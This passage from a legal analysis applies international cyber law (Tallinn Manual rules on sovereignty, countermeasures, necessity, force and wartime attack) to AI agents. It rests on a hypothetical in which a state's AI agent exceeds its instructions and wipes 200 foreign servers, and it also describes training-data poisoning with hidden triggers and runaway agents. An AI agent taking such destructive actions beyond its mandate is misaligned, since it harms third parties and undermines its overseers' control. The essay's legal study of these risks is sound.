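Haataja reaches a similar conclusion in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (2024). He argues that an operation's legality generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects, and that AI raises the risk of a breach by making unintended effects more likely. He is less concerned about offensive operations because their planners generally know what effects to expect.

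In a March 2026 essay, Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, proposes replacing the search for intent with tests of effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. He argues that it can be impossible to reconstruct why a machine-learning system acted as it did, so a rule that depends on intent may require evidence that doesn't exist. He would treat harm as foreseeable if the state deployed the system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision. Much of the legal authority he cites concerns the use of force, so it supports a claim about sovereignty only by analogy.

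The choice between Schmitt and Marques matters when a careful state causes harm that no competent operator could have predicted. Schmitt would hold the state responsible, while under Marques's test it might not be. State A would struggle to avoid responsibility under either approach, because it gave an agent the means to delete data and told it to stop a theft that ran through another country. After the incidents of 2026, State A could hardly call the agent's behaviour unforeseeable.

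### When AI is the target

Van Benthem also considers cyber operations that target AI. In 2024 the UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. Under domestic law, such a designation requires operators to reduce risks and report incidents. She suggests that the designation may also affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply.

Neither ground under Rule 4 depends on whether infrastructure is critical. But the Czech position covers disruption of infrastructure that significantly affects national security, the economy or public health, and a state's designation of infrastructure as critical is useful evidence of such an effect. The designation should not be conclusive, because a state could then expand other states' duties by relabelling its own property. The second ground, interference with governmental functions, depends on how the government uses the system. If a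 ministry relies on an AI model to pay benefits, disabling the model interferes with a governmental function even if no one has designated the data centre as critical.

Theft and tampering are harder to fit into Rule 4. Kurosaki points out that a spy can copy a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) and leave the original working as before, so there is no effect for an effects test to measure.

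Poisoning corrupts training data so that a model learns hidden, harmful behaviour. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. A poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Arguably, it lost functionality as soon as it learned from the corrupted data, but the victim may be unable to prove this until the model fails, perhaps years later. To use the governmental-functions ground, the victim would have to trace a failed public service back to the poisoned data. Intervention is no easier to establish, because secret tampering does not compel a government to change its policy.

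Kurosaki thinks the access test suits these threats better, since under that test the breach occurs when the intruder enters the system. The test covers someone who breaks into a developer's storage, but not someone who puts corrupted pages on the public web and waits for the developer to collect them. In peacetime, then, a state that finds poisoned data in its models often cannot show a breach under the Manual until the damage appears.

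Without a breach, the victim state cannot lawfully take countermeasures. It could still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats.

### Countermeasures and the innocent state

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. Rules 20 to 25 of the Manual set out the conditions. The aim must be to make the responsible state stop or repair its breach, and Chatham House (2024) stresses that punishment is not a permitted purpose. The response must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force, but it need not be a cyber operation or target the systems that caused the harm. For example, a wronged state could disable an unrelated government database belonging to the responsible state.

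Costa Rica also lists three procedural steps: demanding that the responsible state comply with its obligations, giving notice of the planned countermeasure, and offering to negotiate. The International Law Commission allowed for urgent countermeasures in some situations. France, the Netherlands and the United States do not think notice is necessary if it would let the target prepare, and the UK objects to notice that would reveal sensitive capabilities. The CCDCOE explains that countermeasures must end once the responsible state has met its obligations.

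A cannot meet the most basic of these conditions, because B did not wrong A. If another state had sent the thieves, A might have a case against that state, though espionage alone might not be a breach. But Rule 25 does not allow a countermeasure against one state to violate the rights of another, so A would still be answerable to B. A's remaining argument is due diligence, which is weak if A never reported the theft to B.

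Showing that the agent mistook B for the culprit would not help A. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and the International Law Commission said the same. A minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, but the route of the stolen files is weak evidence against B's government, so A would probably lose on that view as well.

### Whether software can meet the conditions

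Most automated defence, such as a firewall that blocks hostile traffic, works inside the defender's own network and doesn't violate anyone's sovereignty. These questions arise when software automatically "hacks back" and strikes at systems abroad. Haataja writes that such software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments to act lawfully.

Before the software strikes, it must establish that a state is behind the attack and which one, then estimate the harm its response will do to foreign systems it may never have examined. An instant response also leaves no time for a demand or notice. Schmitt accepts that a state could sometimes justify responding this way, for example if it could defeat an attack on critical infrastructure only by exploiting an unknown flaw in the responsible state's systems. If the software gets the attribution or the proportionality wrong, the defending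 state has broken the law, and even a reasonable mistake does not excuse it under the majority view.

Chatham House considers the existing rules flexible enough for cyberspace. A state could use that flexibility by having people judge a countermeasure lawful before an AI agent carries it out. During a long campaign, A's lawyers could identify the responsible state, send the demand and notice, list the systems the agent may touch, and limit it to reversible steps such as blocking traffic. This would not help against a sudden attack from an unknown source, which is when a state most wants a machine's speed.

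### Necessity

Necessity (Rule 26) looks more promising for A because it can excuse harm to an innocent state. A would not have to prove who was behind the theft or that the theft broke international law. But A would have to show that wiping the servers was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The wiping must also not have seriously impaired an essential interest of B.

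The theft of ordinary government files would hardly be grave enough for a plea of necessity. Even if the files were vital, A could have disconnected its own systems or asked B to shut down the route, so wiping 200 servers was not the only way to stop the theft. The plea would be stronger if the agent had stopped an operation that was about to cut power to A's hospitals and there had been no time to call anyone.

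Automation makes this plea risky too. Schmitt notes that international law does not precisely define an "essential interest" or a "grave and imminent peril". A programmer cannot simply give the software a list of critical infrastructure, because the test concerns the interest at stake, and an attack on a power company may threaten very little. If the response seriously harmed B's essential interests, A could not escape responsibility by saying that it had not expected the harm.

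B, as the injured state, may have a right to countermeasures of its own. Since the wiping is over, their purpose would be to obtain reparation. B should first ask A to pay for restoring the servers and offer to negotiate. If A refused, B could respond proportionately by suspending an obligation it owes A until A paid. B would act at its own risk, though. If A held the British view of sovereignty, it would say that B broke the law first.

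## Deciding whether an operation counts as force or as an attack in war

B's best claim over the 200 wiped servers was that A had violated its sovereignty. Suppose instead that the servers ran part of B's power grid, and that when A's agent wiped them, 40,000 homes lost electricity and two people who relied on breathing machines at home died. B's ministers would want to know whether they may lawfully strike back.

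Three legal terms sound alike but have different meanings. A use of force is conduct that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits. An armed attack is a use of force so grave that the victim may use force in self-defence under Article 51. In the law of armed conflict, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and the rules on targeting apply to it. A single shot at an enemy soldier is an attack in that sense, regardless of who started the war.

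### Whether the blackout was a use of force

Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) explains the test, which was Rule 11 in that edition. The UN Charter does not define force, but states declined to include economic coercion in 1945 and again 25 years later. An operation that kills or injures people or damages property clearly counts. For less clear cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh. These factors help an adviser predict how other states will describe an operation, but they are not legal criteria.

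Severity is the most important factor, and physical harm above a trivial level is enough by itself. The two deaths would therefore make the operation a use of force if they count as consequences of the wiping. US Defense Department lawyers use a similar test, according to NATO CCDCOE's *Use of force*. They consider whether the injury or damage would be a use of force if a missile or mine had caused it. If nobody had died, B would have to rely on the scope, length and intensity of the blackout.

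Immediacy is how soon the harm appears, which matters because slow harm leaves time for a peaceful settlement. Here the lights went out at once. An AI agent that spent months inside the grid before acting would be harder to assess, because the result would depend on whether the delay was measured from the agent's launch or from its last decision.

AI causes the most trouble for directness, which concerns the chain of causes between the act and the harm. An explosion harms people directly, while sanctions harm them through markets. A's officers ordered the agent to stop a theft. The agent then chose to enter B's servers and wipe them, the grid failed, and the breathing machines stopped. If each of the agent's choices counts as a separate link, hardly any operation by an AI agent will look direct, and a state could make its operations look less like force by supervising them less. It makes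 more sense to treat the agent as A's tool, as Haataja does, and start the chain at the wiping, which led fairly directly to the deaths.

The other factors mostly favour B:

- Invasiveness is high, because the agent broke into the control systems of a power grid, which are normally much better protected than, say, a university's public website.
- The effects are measurable, since B can count servers, homes and deaths. B would have more trouble if A had corrupted an AI model that forecasts demand for electricity, because engineers might be unable to separate the resulting failures from ordinary ones.
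- The operation had a military character because A's cyber command ran it, although the target was civilian.
- State involvement is as close as it can be in law, since the cyber command is an organ of A. Other governments may still be more lenient once they learn that nobody ordered the wiping.
- Presumptive legality helps operations of a kind that international law does not forbid, such as propaganda or espionage. Wiping a grid's servers is not one of them.

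B can therefore call the blackout a use of force with some confidence. A's best reply concerns directness.

### Whether B may answer with force

A use of force does not by itself entitle the victim to use force in return. Rule 71 allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and whether an operation qualifies again depends on its scale and effects. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the "most grave" uses of force and excluded a "mere frontier incident". Most states set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force, but the United States treats the two thresholds as the same, as Haataja notes in his paper for the Australian Army Research Centre.

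An operation that kills two people is close to the threshold for an armed attack. In the 2013 commentary on self-defence, the experts agreed that any use of force that kills or injures people, or damages property, is grave enough to qualify. But the same edition's commentary on the use of force describes that conclusion as requiring "significant" harm. States give much larger examples. The UK's are the downing of a civilian aircraft and interference with a nuclear reactor that causes widespread loss of life. The experts agreed that the 2007 operations against Estonia were not an armed attack, and only some of them thought that Stuxnet was. They also disagreed about whether an operation that crashes a major stock exchange without physically harming anything would qualify.

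Most of the experts considered intention irrelevant to whether an armed attack has occurred, so in their view State A's claim that it never meant to harm anyone would make no difference. Their example was a spying operation that unexpectedly does significant damage to the other state's networks. Others would not call that an armed attack. Most of the experts would also allow a third state to act in self-defence if the effects spilled over its border and were grave enough there.

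But the experts also agreed that only reasonably foreseeable effects count, such as illness after an operation against a water purification plant. Deaths are a foreseeable result of wiping a grid's servers. It is less clear whether the wiping was a foreseeable result of sending the agent, and A could use that doubt to bring intention back into the argument as a question of foreseeability.

B's larger problem is Rule 72, which requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if measures short of force, such as firewalls or diplomacy, cannot be expected to defeat the attack. If A has switched the agent off, the attack is over and force is unnecessary. If the agent is still active, B should first try to shut it out and tell A to recall it. Even the experts who thought intention irrelevant expected the necessity requirement to be hard to meet after an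 accident. Proportionality limits B to the force needed to end the attack, but that force need not be a cyber operation.

Under Rule 73, a state must also respond soon enough for its response to be defence rather than retaliation, although it may treat a series of operations as one campaign if more are likely to follow. B could therefore use force only if it reasonably expected further grave operations and could not stop them any other way. On the facts given here, B probably may not use force and would have to rely on countermeasures and the UN Security Council.

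The same rule allows a state to act before an imminent attack. Most of the experts would let it do so when the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the state is about to lose its last chance of an effective defense. Australia has endorsed this standard. The experts applied it to malware hidden in advance. A logic bomb, which goes off when set conditions occur, is an imminent attack if those conditions are likely. Malware that waits for a remote command becomes an imminent attack only once someone has decided to use it. An AI agent waiting inside a grid with broad instructions fits neither description, because it may choose when to act itself, and the victim's intelligence services would then have no further human decision to discover.

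Most of the experts thought a technology company could also commit an armed attack, even with no state behind it. If a company's runaway agent had caused the blackout, B could in theory act against servers in another country, as long as that country was unable or unwilling to stop the agent. B would normally have to ask that country to stop it first. A minority rejected self-defence against non-state groups, and the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept it. The requirement of necessity would usually rule out force anyway, because the company would want to stop its own agent.

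### Automated self-defence

A defender may have only seconds to stop an operation against a power grid, too little time for a person to approve each step. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that autonomous software can respond quickly enough, and that too strict a reading of proportionality would give an advantage to whoever strikes first. He acknowledges that the software lacks judgement about context, that small changes in its inputs can change its behaviour arbitrarily, and that people may be unable to explain its decisions. Haataja adds that automatic counterstrikes could escalate a conflict at machine speed.

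Margulies proposes giving a state that takes every feasible precaution some leeway, which he calls a "margin of appreciation", for effects that go beyond strict proportionality. The state would map the adversary's networks in advance, have other systems watch the main agent, help to repair the damage afterwards, and regularly review how the agent performs. He acknowledges that a duty to take such precautions in self-defence is not yet law, though he thinks they already count as evidence of due care. An adviser can therefore use them to defend a careful state, but cannot promise a minister that they would excuse an excessive response. Mapping networks in advance is also risky, because the adversary may mistake it for preparation to attack.

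The leeway would not help show that a strike was necessary. Software that can strike back within seconds can often disconnect the threatened system just as fast, and if disconnecting it would stop the attack, the strike is unnecessary. The case for automated force is stronger where disconnection would itself cause the damage, for example by shutting down the power grid.

### The 200 servers in wartime

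Now suppose A and B are already at war, and A's agent wipes the original 200 servers, which technicians restore from backups within three days. Rule 92 defines an attack as an operation that its planners can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. If the wiping is an attack, A may not direct it at civilian servers, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions.

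Otherwise the servers have much less protection. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, explain that a commander must still take "constant care" to spare civilians. They also write that operations short of attack may be directed only at military objectives, but they leave this limit out of their worked example.

Experts have disagreed about the threshold since the first Tallinn meetings, and the dispute came up again in 2026 at CyCon, the Tallinn centre's annual conference. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, orders the views from narrowest to broadest. He also mentions the possible view that no cyber operation is an attack by itself, but nobody seems to defend it publicly. The table applies the other views to the 200 servers.

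| What makes an operation an attack | Who holds the view | The 200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, death or physical damage | All the Tallinn experts, as a minimum; Israel and Denmark | Not an attack, because the hardware was undamaged |
| Loss of function that requires new physical parts | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine's defence ministry | Not an attack, because no server needed new parts |
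| Loss of function without physical damage | A minority of the Tallinn experts; the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); France, Ireland and Costa Rica | An attack, because the servers stopped working |
| Loss or corruption of data, even if the system still works | Several states, including Germany | An attack, even if the servers had stayed online |

France's position fits these facts closely. France counts even a temporary loss of service as an attack if the other side has to act to restore the system, for instance by reinstalling a network. Israel's position leads to the opposite result, because Israel doesn't count a loss of function as an attack unless physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it.

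Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states mentioned the notion of attack in their national positions. They class 12 as taking a broad view and six as taking a narrow one. The other six did not elaborate or wanted further study. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, New Zealand counts loss of functionality as an attack if it is "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic treat this as a narrow view, but NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand with France and Germany.

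Ukraine's view comes from an internal Green Paper that its defence ministry is still developing. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) as a middle position between the Tallinn majority and a broader reading. But according to Liivoja, the Tallinn majority already accepted that needing new parts counts as damage, so Ukraine has in substance joined the majority. Zavorotko thinks the December 2023 operation against the mobile operator Kyivstar, which cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days, can plausibly meet the Green Paper's test. She does not identify any hardware that Kyivstar had to replace, and without such hardware the outage fits the broader reading better.

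If the servers ran the grid, the views would largely converge. Denmark, Switzerland, the United States and several other states count foreseeable indirect harm, and the ICRC gives the example of patients who die when a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's power. A could still argue under Rule 92 that it had no reason to expect its agent to wipe anything, but that argument gets weaker each time a similar agent exceeds its instructions.

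### Why the status of data matters more with AI

The broadest view in the table depends on whether data is an "object", since the law protects civilian objects from attack. Only 11 states have taken a public position, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven consider data an object, at least in some circumstances. Israel and Denmark do not, because an object is traditionally something visible and tangible, and two others want further study. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected would create a serious gap.

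Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with malware aimed at a power grid that supplies a military data centre and a civilian one. If planners expect fires, the operation is an attack whether or not data counts as an object, but they must count lost social security records as civilian harm only if it does. If planners expect the malware only to delete data, the operation is an attack only if data counts as an object. Treating data as an object can also favour cyber operations, because an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least, which may mean deleting military data instead of destroying the building.

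An AI model is data, and so is its training material. An enemy could corrupt the model a hospital uses to set priorities among patients without damaging a machine or interrupting the service. On the narrow view, this is an attack only if the planners can reasonably expect it to hurt someone. According to the Lieber Institute's account of a workshop on AI and cyber operations, a poisoned language model may also write code for other systems, which spreads the fault and makes its source harder to trace. Germany and Costa Rica both take broad views of what counts as an attack, but they say that merely copying data is not one, so copying a model would not count.

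Some lawyers would protect only essential data. Participants at the workshop objected that it is hard to say when data stops being essential. Thanapat Chatinakrob, a speaker at NUS CIL's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, would instead protect data that performs the functions of physical infrastructure. His test would cover the hospital's model, but it leaves hard cases where civilians and the military use the same data.

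### A difference of degree

The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held the workshop on 12 and 13 November 2025. Klaudia Klonowska's report for the Lieber Institute concludes that AI makes cyber operations harder to detect, larger in scale and available to more people, but that existing law still applies. Some participants thought AI made only a difference of degree, because they did not expect it to change the range of effects a cyber operation can have. Those who disagreed warned that the number of operations may soon exceed what states can defend against.

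The argument that an operation's effects are unchanged works for rules that depend on what the operation did. It is less convincing for Rule 92 and the rules on proportionality and precautions, which depend on what people could expect beforehand. Malware that rewrites its own code may be much harder to predict even if its effects are not new.

The workshop also considered what a reasonable commander can know. A fast operation leaves less time for precautions, so it may be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it. Participants worried that commanders would skip the check out of habit even when they had time. A commander who wants more information may not get it, because tests of AI systems are limited and sabotage can go unnoticed for a long time. Even a commander acting in good faith may therefore not know whether relying on the system is reasonable.

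Civilian engineers who maintain an AI system can lose their protection from attack, because civilians are protected only while they are not taking a direct part in hostilities. Most participants thought that someone who had built an AI tool but no longer controlled or oversaw it was not taking part, just as a civilian who has planted a roadside bomb and left is no longer taking part unless likely to do it again. They disagreed about engineers who deploy with the forces. Some would remove protection only while an engineer is retraining or changing the system. Others would remove it for as long as the engineer is available to update the system, which could be the whole length of a contract. The second view seems too broad, since it would allow an engineer to be attacked while asleep or on leave because of work that may never be needed.

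### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Rule 110 covers weapons review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also defines attack, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review of a missile remains useful because the missile doesn't change. At the Singapore meeting, Anviksha Pachori argued that such reviews are insufficient for autonomous systems, which continue to change after deployment. According to NUS CIL, she called for continuous review and for safeguards in the design. Jonathan Kwik, one of the Lieber Manual's drafters, wanted lawyers to examine training data and testing as well, since these shape a system's behaviour before anyone uses it.

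No legal office can reassess a system after every small update, so continuous review needs rules for which changes require a new assessment. A state could require one whenever engineers retrain the model, give it new tools or let it operate in a different kind of network. Permission for A's agent to delete files on foreign servers would have deserved a separate review. If software rewrites itself during an operation, there is no time for a new review, so reviewers would have to approve limits beforehand that the software cannot change, such as a fixed list of systems it may enter.
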